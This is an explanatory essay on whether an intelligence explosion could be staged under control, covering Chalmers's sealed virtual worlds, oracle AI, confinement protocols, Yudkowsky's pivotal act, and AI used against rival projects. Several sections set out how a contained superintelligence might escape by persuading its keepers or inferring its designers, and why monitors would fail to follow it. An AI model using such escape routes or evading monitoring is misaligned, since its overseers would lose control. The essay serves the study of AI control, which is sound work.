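# Could an intelligence explosion be staged under control and used to decide the future?

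## What a staged intelligence explosion would be, and why anyone would want one

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI systems. A staged explosion is one that its makers start on purpose, in a closed setting, and can slow, inspect or stop when they choose. Nobody has carried one out. Writers on the future of AI have proposed it for different purposes. Some want only to study a very capable AI before it has any contact with the world. Others want to use it, most often to stop every other AI project before one of them builds something that kills people or takes control away from them. Critics answer that the plan would fail, or that it would be disastrous if it succeeded.

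### Good's argument and Vinge's doubt

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

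The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the same passage but stops just before that condition. The condition matters because Good wanted the machine built, and built early. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on it. He expected the machine itself to provide the method of control. This is circular, because people could rely on the machine's advice about how to control it only if they already had grounds to trust it.

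Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a chain of premises. AI will reach human level, soon afterwards it will surpass the most intelligent human, and soon after that it will be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds unless something intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. The last step also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point and there is no explosion. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he leans towards thinking that the gains would hold up.

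METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Human researchers still control the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders must take much of the estimate on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

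The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument but thought Good had stopped short of its most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) objected that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He was also answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could confine superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers, examine their output and use it safely.

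Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and illustrated the problem with physical confinement in a thought experiment. You are locked in your house with a thin data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. At that ratio, half a minute for your masters is about a year for you, and an hour is more than a century. This is a mild case, because the prisoner has an ordinary human mind that merely runs fast. Vinge thought that a better kind of mind would differ from ours far more profoundly, in ways he found hard to describe.

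He was also unconvinced by building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly inferior to the unrestricted version, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous version.

Vinge's analogy of a prisoner in a house proves less than it seems to. It assumes that the prisoner knows what the masters are like and wants to get out, and that the masters act on advice. Whoever owns the computer an AI runs on can try to change each of these conditions, and can also set the AI's speed. Vinge's argument is also weakest at the start, when the AI is not yet much faster or cleverer than the people outside. A staged explosion is largely an attempt to learn as much as possible, and perhaps to do whatever is necessary, during that early period.

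### The vocabulary, with one imaginary laboratory

The *take-off* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For example, a laboratory's best system might be able to do the work of a competent research engineer in January, and its successors might outdo the entire staff at everything by December. The take-off is staged if the laboratory chose when to begin, works in a closed setting and can halt between one generation of systems and the next.

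The laboratory runs its systems on computers with no network connection, and a person reads every line of output before anyone acts on it. Limits like these on what an AI can learn about the outside world and do to it are called *containment*. Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", an explosion inside a virtual world from which nothing escapes, and conceded that nobody could fully achieve it.

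*Alignment* is a property of the AI itself. An aligned AI pursues what its makers intend, even when it could do otherwise. Suppose the staff ask their system to list the security flaws in a piece of software. An aligned system lists them all, including one it could have used to escape and whose omission nobody would have noticed. Alignment is hard to verify for anyone who relies on containment, because a system that behaves well behind a barrier may be aligned or may simply lack the opportunity to behave badly, and the two can look the same from the outside.

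Building a *limited AI*, which carries out one bounded task and has no open-ended goals, would make alignment less demanding. Such a program might design a vaccine against a given virus and then stop. Chalmers saw the appeal of this approach, at least with a responsible controller in charge. He doubted that such systems could go very far, because general intelligence may be the best route to high intelligence, and he expected less limited systems to follow eventually. But he conceded that limited AI might be a useful first step.

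The remaining two terms concern the laboratory's rivals. Its *lead* is how far ahead of the next project it is, measured in time. If it reaches some level of capability in March and its closest competitor gets there in September, the lead is six months. Six months may ordinarily mean a slightly better product, but during a fast take-off it could cover most of the gap between an AI with the ability of a competent engineer and one that no human team can match. This is why people who expect a fast take-off consider even short leads so important.

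A *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A state would have one if it could disable every other country's missiles and computer networks in one night, with no fear of retaliation. The laboratory could be a year ahead and still lack such an advantage if it could only use the year to write better software.

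### Staging, containing and directing

People who discuss these plans tend to treat three decisions as one. Staging means deciding the pace of the take-off, including who starts it and whether they can halt it. Containing means deciding what barrier to put between the AI and the world. Directing means deciding how to use what the take-off produces.

Each is possible without the others. Chalmers describes a "cautious intelligence explosion" that is staged but has no containment. Its makers give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and only then decide whether to build the next generation, which starts out with the same aversion. A laboratory could also use containment without staging, by sealing a computer, letting the process inside run without limiting its speed, and looking at the result when it has finished. And a government could race ahead without either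 and use the result against its enemies.

The distinction matters because an objection to one part of a plan often doesn't apply to the rest. Vinge's prisoner is a problem for containment but not an objection to going slowly. Chalmers wants both staging and containment so that people can find out whether the systems are benign and, if they are, open the barriers gradually. He does not propose using the systems to stop other projects. Adding that goal creates a further difficulty, because the AI must then have a large, quick effect on the world that the people affected do not want.

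### Two ways in which such an AI would be a weapon

An AI that its holders direct against others is a weapon, and it could be used in two ways. The first is to stop rival AI projects by force. The laboratory's system might break into the data centres where competitors train their models and ruin the training, or disable the specialised chips there. In theory, the aim is only to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The second is to use force for the ends of a nation or group, which might be conquest, permanent rule, or the defeat of an enemy that has nothing to do with AI.

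Chalmers describes an extreme form of the second use in a footnote, where he calls it a "singularity bomb". He presents it as an especially bad case of what may happen when financial, intellectual or military competition pushes developers to ignore safety constraints. The bomb is an AI of more than human intelligence whose designers make it value, above all, the destruction of the planet or of a certain population. Its second value is to create ever more intelligent systems that share its values, until they achieve the first goal. Unlike people using an ordinary weapon, who choose the target and the means each time, the designers would choose the target once and leave the means to the AI systems.

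The singularity bomb is, by the definition above, an aligned AI, because it pursues exactly what its makers intend. Alignment protects the world from an AI whose aims diverge from those of its makers, but not from the makers themselves. Anyone who proposes to stage an explosion and direct the product must therefore show both that the AI will follow instructions and that the instructions will be good.

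In practice the two uses are hard to separate. A project that stops all the others has the only advanced AI in the world, whatever its original aim, and the means of shutting down a foreign data centre would probably also work against a foreign power grid. A rival government could not easily tell which use the project intended, and might act before it knew.

### Why a safe AI might not be enough

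Despite these risks, there is a reason to go beyond inspection: building one safe AI would show that safety is possible, but it would not stop others from building dangerous ones. Suppose a careful project takes its time, solves alignment and builds a safe AI. If it then does nothing in particular, other projects continue, the knowledge and hardware spread, and a careless team may build a dangerous AI two or five years later. To use invented figures, if each careless project had a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, and twenty such projects ran independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64 per cent.

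On this view, it also doesn't help for careful developers to abstain. Vinge thought that laws against advanced automation only ensure that someone else gets it first, because the economic and military advantage is so strong. Chalmers heard much the same from cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, when they discussed whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Neither is much evidence, since Vinge asserts the strength of competition more than he demonstrates it, and the cadets were guessing about their own government. But if enough governments and companies hold this belief, they will act on it whether or not it is true.

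Some writers argue that the first careful project should carry out a *pivotal act*, one that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, most often by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Others would give the task to a state or an alliance. Still others prefer many smaller measures by many institutions, or hope that an agreement to slow down or halt AI development would remove the dilemma.

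There are possible ways out of the dilemma. Later projects might copy the careful one's methods, particularly if the safe way of building AI turned out to be cheap. The first safe AI might also protect people from later, worse ones without anyone attacking anything. Chalmers touches on this possibility, suggesting that other AI systems might block an AI that was trying to create ever greater successors, provided it was not the first of its kind. The strength of the dilemma therefore depends on whether defence can keep up with attack when both sides have advanced AI. Good defences elsewhere would help little if a single careless project could do irreparable harm before anyone reacted.

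### Five conditions for success

A project that means to stage an explosion, contain it and use the product to settle the matter has to meet five conditions.

1. Its lead lasts long enough. Every halt for inspection uses up some of the lead, and the project has to finish before the next one builds a comparable system.
2. Containment holds while capability grows. The prisoner becomes more capable at every stage, and the jailers stay much as they were.
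3. The contained AI can still do something decisive. A system that can only print text for a few people to read has to change the world through them, or its makers have to let it out.
4. Rivals do not pre-empt the project. A government that hears of the plan may steal the system, sabotage it, attack it, or rush its own.
5. Those who hold the result use it, and the time it buys, well.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet without undermining others. Slow, careful stages help containment but reduce the project's lead. A tighter barrier makes both escape and decisive action harder. Secrecy may keep rivals from striking early, but it also leaves fewer people able to object if the holders have bad plans for the result. Even without such conflicts, a project with an 80% chance of meeting each of the five conditions would have only about a one in three chance of meeting them all, if the conditions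 were independent.

Some failures are also much worse than others. A project that only loses its lead has wasted a lot of money and perhaps sped up its competitors. If containment fails and the AI inside is not aligned, the project causes the catastrophe it set out to prevent. A project that meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth gives a decisive strategic advantage to people who will misuse it, and nobody else will be strong enough to stop them.

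## The case for growing superintelligence inside a sealed world

Chalmers proposed that the makers of a very capable AI first create it in a virtual world, a simulated environment inside a computer, and examine it there before giving it free access to the real world. However carefully they design it to be benign, he argued, they will want to verify that they succeeded. An AI with a robot body can hurt people during the examination and may compete with them for space and energy.

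He presented the idea in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. As Wood (2009) reported in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, the talk compared direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution as routes to greater machine intelligence. Chalmers favored evolution, in which programs vary, compete and reproduce. That method needs an environment, so a virtual world suits it well. The paper he published the next year also allows for the other routes.

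### From a closed world to an open one

The makers write the laws of the virtual world so that nothing its inhabitants do can let them leave. Chalmers's rule for this is "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulated world. Inside the virtual world, the AI can freely experiment, deal with other inhabitants and design better AI, which can design better AI in turn. In principle this could continue until it produced a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

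The makers watch the inhabitants but do not speak to them. They withhold information about humanity by giving the inhabitants no human texts and by designing a world with few oddities, because an intelligent inhabitant could learn something about the designers from the design. Ideally, nothing would hint that the world had designers. Wood quotes Chalmers as saying that preventing information from leaking in is "the key to controllable singularity". An AI that does not know people exist cannot plan how to manipulate them. It also has no reason to fake good behaviour for an audience, so the makers learn more from watching it.

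Chalmers suggests that the time to decide what to do with the systems may come when they start to design others as intelligent as themselves. The makers can leave the systems in isolation if they dislike what they have found. If the systems look helpful, the makers lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to physical machines and giving them access to their own code.

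Chalmers condensed his advice into seven maxims, some of which concern the AI's design more than its surroundings:

1. Start with AI based on humans, if possible. This means enhancing human brains or emulating them on a computer. The results would probably share basic human values, including faults that people at least understand.
2. Otherwise, give the AI values friendly to humans, such as concern for their survival and obedience to their commands.
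3. Make the earliest AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slowly.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
6. Provide no way out of those worlds.
7. Let in as little information as possible.

The advice on values is hard to combine with the advice on information. An AI cannot care about human survival, or obey human commands, if it has never heard of humans. Its makers could try to give it a general concern for other minds and watch how it treats its neighbours in the virtual world. But those neighbours would be more or less its equals, so kindness towards them would be weak evidence of how it would treat people, who might think far more slowly than it does and who had kept it locked up.

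Martin Budden, a reader who commented on Wood's report, had a similar worry. He thought an intelligence raised without human contact might be too alien to deal with and would probably see people as its jailers, whereas one that grew up among people might feel some affection for its "rather dimwitted parents". Lowering the barriers gradually would give people some time to find out which kind they had, but only after the AI had learned that people exist.

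### A brake inside the AI

In Chalmers's "cautious intelligence explosion", each generation of AI has an aversion to creating successors. This stops the process until the human makers decide to continue, whether or not they have also built a barrier. To continue, they build a related system that does design successors.

Chalmers considers an aversion to creating successors "very far from foolproof" as a safeguard. Another value could override it. In a crisis, he suggests, saving the world might require creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. The makers may also be unable to instil the aversion. A programmer who writes an AI's goals directly can include it, but in learning and evolution the makers shape goals only indirectly, by rewarding or selecting certain behaviour. This is a particular problem for evolution, the method Chalmers backed in 2009,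 even though it suits a virtual world well. He warns that systems that have evolved to reproduce successfully are unlikely to defer to other species, and an aversion to creating successors is close to the opposite of what evolution favours.

Another weakness of the procedure is that the makers study one system but use a slightly different one to design the next generation, because the designer has to lack the aversion. What they learned from the first system may not hold for one with different values.

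How long the aversion would last also depends on whether values are independent of reason. David Hume held that they are, so a system with any level of intelligence could want anything at all. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject the aversion as irrational, although it might also be more moral than its makers. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, under which greater intelligence gives an AI no reason to drop either the aversion or a harmful value.

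### Why a superintelligence would get out

Chalmers does not believe that a truly leakproof world is possible, or that it would have a point if it were. To be useful or interesting, an AI must affect people somehow. People must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out.

The people outside can also let the AI out at any time by connecting it to the internet or to physical machines. They will feel some pressure to do so, because many of the benefits of advanced AI depend on such access. If the AI can talk to them, it could tell them, perhaps truthfully, about the diseases it would cure and the people it would save from dying in the coming months. Chalmers argues that a superintelligence would understand human psychology well enough to find the words that would persuade them. Even without a conversation, an AI that had read human texts could work out how people think, then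 act within its own world in ways that lead observers to let it out.

This is his reason for keeping information out, but he doubts that doing so would be enough. A superintelligence might notice hints that the designers had overlooked, or it might act on the mere possibility that designers exist. He concludes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

The argument is weaker for an AI that knows nothing about people than for one that has read their books. To persuade someone, you need some idea of what they are like. An AI that knows only that it might have a designer cannot tell whether that designer would reward obedience, ingenuity or silence. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that there may be a limit to how much any thinker can do with limited information. So a superintelligence that knew nothing about humanity might stay in its sealed world. It would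 be difficult, though, to keep it ignorant while still getting something useful out of it.

### What remains for weaker systems

Chalmers thinks the plan is still worth following for AI at or somewhat above human level. If the makers provide no exit and avoid communicating with the systems, he thinks they can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which they can observe the systems without giving them control over our world. He adds that this is almost certainly safer than giving early AI a physical body. That is a fairly low standard, since software with an internet connection can do a lot of harm without a body.

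A virtual world also slows its inhabitants down. They cannot run faster than the host computer allows, and simulating a whole physical world would take enormous computing power. A design that needs less has simple physics and runs the inhabitants' minds as separate programs, much as video games do. Inhabitants who looked inside their own heads would find no brain, so Chalmers expects that they would become dualists, who believe the mind is separate from the body. They would also struggle to improve themselves unless their makers gave them access to the processes that do their thinking.

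Chalmers concludes that an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world may be limited, at least while computing power is scarce. He adds that this may not be a bad thing, because the makers can then study early systems without worrying about an explosion. But a world too slow for an explosion is a poor place to grow a superintelligence, so the plan would become a way to inspect AI instead.

Systems that fail the inspection pose a further problem, because Chalmers thinks switching off a simulation with conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide. He takes the possibility that they are conscious seriously, since he holds that a computer that duplicated a brain's internal organisation would also duplicate its mind. He suggests slowing the simulation's clock and working on different systems in other virtual worlds in the meantime.

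The inhabitants might not notice a change in their world's speed. Hutter observes that if their thoughts and surroundings speed up or slow down together, nothing changes for them except the apparent speed of the outside world, if they can see it. But slowing a world enough is almost the same as stopping it. Inhabitants who live through one second per century of outside time haven't been killed, but they have almost no future. A project that tried hundreds of designs might also end up with hundreds of worlds that it could neither release nor, in good conscience, switch off.

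### Would anything grow there, and could anyone see it?

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. He answered them in 2012, and by his count about seven rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion outright.

One sceptic, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, objected that intelligence depends on having a body in a real environment, so an intelligence cut off from such an environment could not explode. In Chalmers's account, Heylighen also argued that values can only come from a rich environment, and that an AI without values would lack something it needs to keep improving, so its growth would level off.

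Chalmers replied that AI developers can supply whatever is missing, either by putting the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. Simulating the surroundings takes more computing power, and he allowed an extra century for it. He did not present this rough estimate as science.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot become superintelligent, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to seal the AI in. A robot body puts the AI in our world, which is what the plan was meant to avoid. A simulated culture copied from ours would tell the inhabitants a great deal about humanity. The makers could instead let the inhabitants develop their own culture, but they would have to wait for it and might not understand the result. Another reader of Wood's report, gwern, argued more practically that a virtual world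 capable of growing an AI would need constant data and intervention from its keepers.

Hutter, a computer scientist, is sympathetic to Chalmers but asks what people outside would see if an explosion happened in a virtual society. In what he calls an outward explosion, the society turns more and more matter into computers. People would soon have to compete with it for materials and lose. A sealed world could at most have an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer.

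For a while, the people outside could record an inward explosion and replay it slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. To use invented figures, suppose the inhabitants live through 1,000 days for each day outside, and the staff need a full day to review each of them. After a week, the staff would be 19 years behind. Hutter expects that their equipment would eventually be unable to keep up at all, and they could monitor only coarse properties of the whole, like physicists measuring a gas. He adds that an advanced society has good reasons to compress its information, and maximally compressed information looks the same as random noise.

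Chalmers's plan depends on observation, so this objection is serious. The makers can slow the computer's clock to deal with the speed, but that doesn't make what they see easier to understand. A beginner watching two chess grandmasters doesn't understand the game any better if the players take an hour over each move. Hutter grants that slow replay would be enough if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, but he thinks that unlikely.

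Chalmers replied that he was somewhat more inclined to think an explosion would be visible. Even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and an outward one might involve a brief period of interaction with people, "or alternatively, sudden death". He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process. He thought the inhabitants would probably notice, because some processes in their world would not speed up with the rest, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. His answer gives the makers little help with the inspection, because they might infer from effects outside the computer that something enormous was happening, but not whether it was benign.

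In his paper, Hutter also calls an explosion implausible in a world with fixed computing power, even if its inhabitants keep finding better algorithms. If he is right, the makers have an effective way to slow or stop an explosion, because they decide how much hardware to add. But he offers little argument for this claim.

He also expects that in a world with many competing inhabitants, those that seek computing resources will spread and the others will die out, until nearly all want as much computing power as they can get. They would then have an obvious reason to want the computers outside. Hutter thinks a tightly regulated society, or a world with a single inhabitant, might be more peaceful. But either would require the makers to give up the open competition that makes evolution work.

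In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist and we would be doomed. In Chalmers's summary, the argument relies on Bostrom's idea that simulated beings probably far outnumber unsimulated ones, which means we are probably simulated too. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we became superintelligent and threatened them. Prinz was not predicting this, because he thought Chalmers's reasoning had flaws.

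Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might run millions at once, as people leave programs running overnight, and collect statistics at the end. These simulations would pose little danger to their creators, since leaks come mostly from simulations that somebody is watching, so the creators would have no need to destroy them.

The makers of a sealed world could do the same and look only at summary figures after a run. They would be safer but would learn much less. They might be able to work out from the figures how quickly the inhabitants developed or how often they fought, but hardly whether a particular AI was safe to release.

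### An AI that only answers questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a narrower way to use a confined AI, because the general problem of making a superintelligence safe had proved considerably harder than expected. Their Oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions, and people decide what to do with each answer. A chemist might ask it for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, then choose whether to make it. *Thinking inside the box* found considerable challenges even in this restricted case.

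An oracle is almost the reverse of Chalmers's sealed world, where the makers watch but never talk to the systems inside. An oracle's only job is to talk to people, and it has to know a great deal about our world to give useful answers. Chalmers thought these two things, communication and knowledge of our world, would let a superintelligence out. In return, people get help with real problems from the first day.

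The restriction on action is also weaker than it sounds, because the AI affects the world whenever people do what its answers recommend. People keep control only to the extent that they can judge those answers. The chemist can test a compound on cells before giving it to anyone, but a machine design that no engineer understands would be much harder to check. And people would want a superintelligence mainly for answers they could not have found themselves.

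Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated Chalmers's problem as one of computer security. He defined what he calls the AI confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. As Chalmers notes, Butler Lampson raised a precursor to this problem in 1973, when he asked how to keep a program that handles confidential data from leaking it. Yampolskiy claims only that his protocol "might delay" harm from a superintelligence while humanity benefits from it.

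He also holds that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers replied that he was not sure he agreed, because somebody will probably produce an unconfined, smarter-than-human AI sooner or later, and it is better if the first one is benign.

Chalmers and Yampolskiy disagree about the purpose of confinement. Chalmers treats it as probation, so his plan needs a reliable test of whether the AI is benign. Yampolskiy's plan doesn't need such a test, but his barrier has to hold indefinitely, and a protocol that only delays harm can't provide that. Chalmers's case for release is strong if the test is good, but with a poor test, the first unconfined superintelligence might be a dangerous one that its makers had certified as safe.

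### AI that has already read about people

Developers train today's leading AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, so these systems start out with the knowledge of our world that Chalmers thought a superintelligence should never have. A project that trained a system this way and then put it in a virtual world would follow the maxim about virtual worlds but break the one about information, because the system would already have read about computers, AI companies and the practice of testing AI.

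The makers of such a system can't rely on its ignorance, but they might still hope to keep it unsure whether its world is real, so that it behaves well in case somebody is testing it. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this wouldn't work on a superintelligence, which would recognise reality as the first place it had been that could explain everything it had seen, including how it came to exist. It might still wonder whether there was a further simulator beyond our physics, but it would have no particular reason to think that this simulator cared how a superintelligence treated us. The argument is plausible for a superintelligence, but it leaves open what a much weaker system would notice.

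A project could in principle return to Chalmers's design and train an AI without any human text. It would have to find another source for the knowledge and skill that current systems get from that text. Even if it found one, training would probably take a long time, and the project would lose its lead to competitors who used the text. Leaving out only the most sensitive material, such as writing about how people test AI, would set the project back less. But a capable system might infer what was missing from what remained, much as Chalmers's virtual inhabitants might learn about their designers from quirks of the design.

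Training on human text also has the advantage of removing the conflict between teaching an AI to care about people and keeping it from learning about them. A system that has read what people write about harm, fairness and promises can at least understand an instruction that mentions them, and its makers can question it in ordinary language. It faintly resembles the human-based AI of Chalmers's first maxim, although it learns from human writing and does not copy human brains. A system can still know what people value without valuing it, so this training does not guarantee alignment.

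Developers have also departed from the advice about successors. Chalmers wanted early systems to be averse to creating new ones, but AI now helps build AI, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's AI development to it. His optimism about early systems assumed that their makers would give them no way out and avoid communicating with them. People talk to today's systems constantly, so containing one depends on the barrier, the system's alignment, or the system not yet being clever enough to escape.

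## The case for one decisive act by the first careful project

A laboratory that has raised an AI in a closed setting, inspected it and found it safe still has to decide what to do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the laboratory would soon have to use the AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He made this argument in a written conversation with another researcher, Richard Ngo, in September 2021, and again in 2022 in a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Both times he used it to show how hard the problem is, and he did not think humanity was on course to solve it.

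### The argument step by step

1. Above some level of capability, an unaligned AI kills everyone. Its makers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but at that level they have to succeed on the first try.
2. More and more developers reach that level. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.
3. Restraint by the leading developers only delays this. Weaker groups catch up as chips and methods improve, unless all such progress stops everywhere on Earth.
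4. A safe AI that is too weak to affect the other developers doesn't help, since one of them will still build a stronger one.
5. The first developers to have a powerful AI must therefore use it, while they are still few, to do something that prevents the rest from building a lethal one.
6. They should choose whichever act needs the least dangerous AI.

People often suggested to Yudkowsky that developers use AI only for tasks that seem safe. He answered that a sponge is safe too, but it won't stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later.

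The fifth step assumes that people can't stop the other developers without AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if they could, they could do it now, and he knew of no way. He also holds that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop them. The project would therefore have to run a system able to kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, much as engineers rely on a nuclear reactor's design to keep the core from melting. Chalmers's virtual world would no longer protect people once the project gave the AI a task this large.

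As a gentler option, Ngo suggested having the first powerful AI work on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having it do engineering, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo could also imagine an AI that was far better than people at proving theorems but had no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that working out how to build such an AI would immediately become the most important line of research if it could save the world, but he didn't know of a theorem whose proof would do that.

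In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky estimated that only a few developers would have such an AI for three months to two years before the capability spread, and he called that the best case. He did not derive these figures. A project might have time to inspect one generation of systems in three months, or to do several rounds of inspection in two years, before it had to act.

His standard for success is lower than the word "alignment" may suggest. He would accept an AI that carried out the act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without that textbook, they have to find working methods within a time limit and get them right on the first try. He thought either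 constraint alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

### The careful project, and what the act would buy

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) had already reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to describe what it thought was the most likely way of getting there.

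To choose such a future wisely, humanity needs a stable period in which it can learn and think without hurry. Somebody must first end the "acute risk period", when advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI expected this to require a new technology, which AI would develop. The AI should have only the abilities that the job requires, because each additional ability makes alignment harder. MIRI called this "minimal aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Some readers took it to mean a minimally aligned AI, so Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained that only the capabilities should be minimal.

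The project that built this AI would need good security, secrecy about its research, enough resources, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. It would also have to give alignment work high priority and have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

The developers would also have to understand what every part of their AI was doing. MIRI thought they would need to choose a suitable kind of AI early, because aligning most other kinds afterwards would take years. If MIRI was right, a project that chose badly would probably use up even the two-year lead that Yudkowsky later gave as the top of his range.

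In this scenario, the act postpones the big decisions about the future. MIRI expected that anyone who rushed to impose a particular idea of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes. Postponing those decisions is different from using AI to conquer the world for one's own ends, but only if the people who carry out the act wait while others deliberate.

### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky has in mind a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website where he wrote up his ideas about alignment, defines the term strictly as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI. Making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today might qualify, and so might preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence.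 A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

The definition of a pivotal act does not require force or a single actor, but Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, complained that many people take the term to mean some dystopian plan to take over the world with AI. This may be because of how the term spread. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, it dates from 2015 but caught on quickly only after MIRI published Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo and others in 2021. The post's author thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition. In those conversations, the context was an act that stops other developers.

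"Pivotal" originally covered disasters too. An AI wiping out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event, since it would also make a difference a billion years later. In November 2021 an editor of the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, narrowed the term to good events. People who asked how hard pivotal acts are nearly always meant good ones, and including disasters would change the answer completely, because destroying the world looked far easier than saving it. The entry now uses "existential catastrophe" for disasters.

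Arbital also describes "pivotal act" as a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should take special care not to. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher knows how to write a paper about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Even if every link holds, the paper would hardly change humanity's chances, because truck drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on relations between countries. If the paper counted as pivotal anyway, funding would go to whatever work researchers found easiest to finish.

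The same test excludes an AI sealed so tightly that it can only check whether theorems chosen in advance are provable. It might advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but so many other things advance mathematics that it would be unlikely to make much difference. Arbital allows that someone may still think of a brilliant use for it.

Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and most of the other cards are lesser inventions. Somebody deals until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 per cent to 51 is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that prevents any ace from appearing would be enormously important, but not necessarily good, because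 it rules out the red aces too.

In a world of 8 billion people, raising the chance that everyone survives by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Forty acts that each added one point would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 per cent to 90, although none of them would count as pivotal. Arbital's reason for setting the threshold so high is that people tend to settle for manageable problems and need a word that reminds them to look for big opportunities. That is a good reason to have the word, but it doesn't show that a single act has to secure a good outcome by itself.

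### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times the speed

One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act involves no attack. The makers of a limited AI have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can still develop very advanced technology. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them on a computer as accurately as possible, then use the device to upload fifty researchers, whose minds run at 10,000 times normal speed.

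In a 30-day month, each researcher lives through 300,000 days, or about 821 years. Together the fifty gain about 41,000 years. Even one day in the outside world gives each of them 27 years, most of a career.

The upload counts as pivotal because it greatly improves the researchers' chances of solving alignment, though they may still fail. It turns a six-month lead into 5,000 years for finding and checking an answer, so they don't have to rush as they would if they worked at the same speed as their rivals. It also passes the test that the truck-driver paper fails, because without it there would be no uploaded researchers.

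The gain would be smaller if alignment depends heavily on experiments. A test that takes the computers a day of outside time would keep the researchers waiting for 27 years of their own time. They could make up for some of this by thinking harder about each result, but they would still make less progress in 821 years than if they could run experiments as fast as they think.

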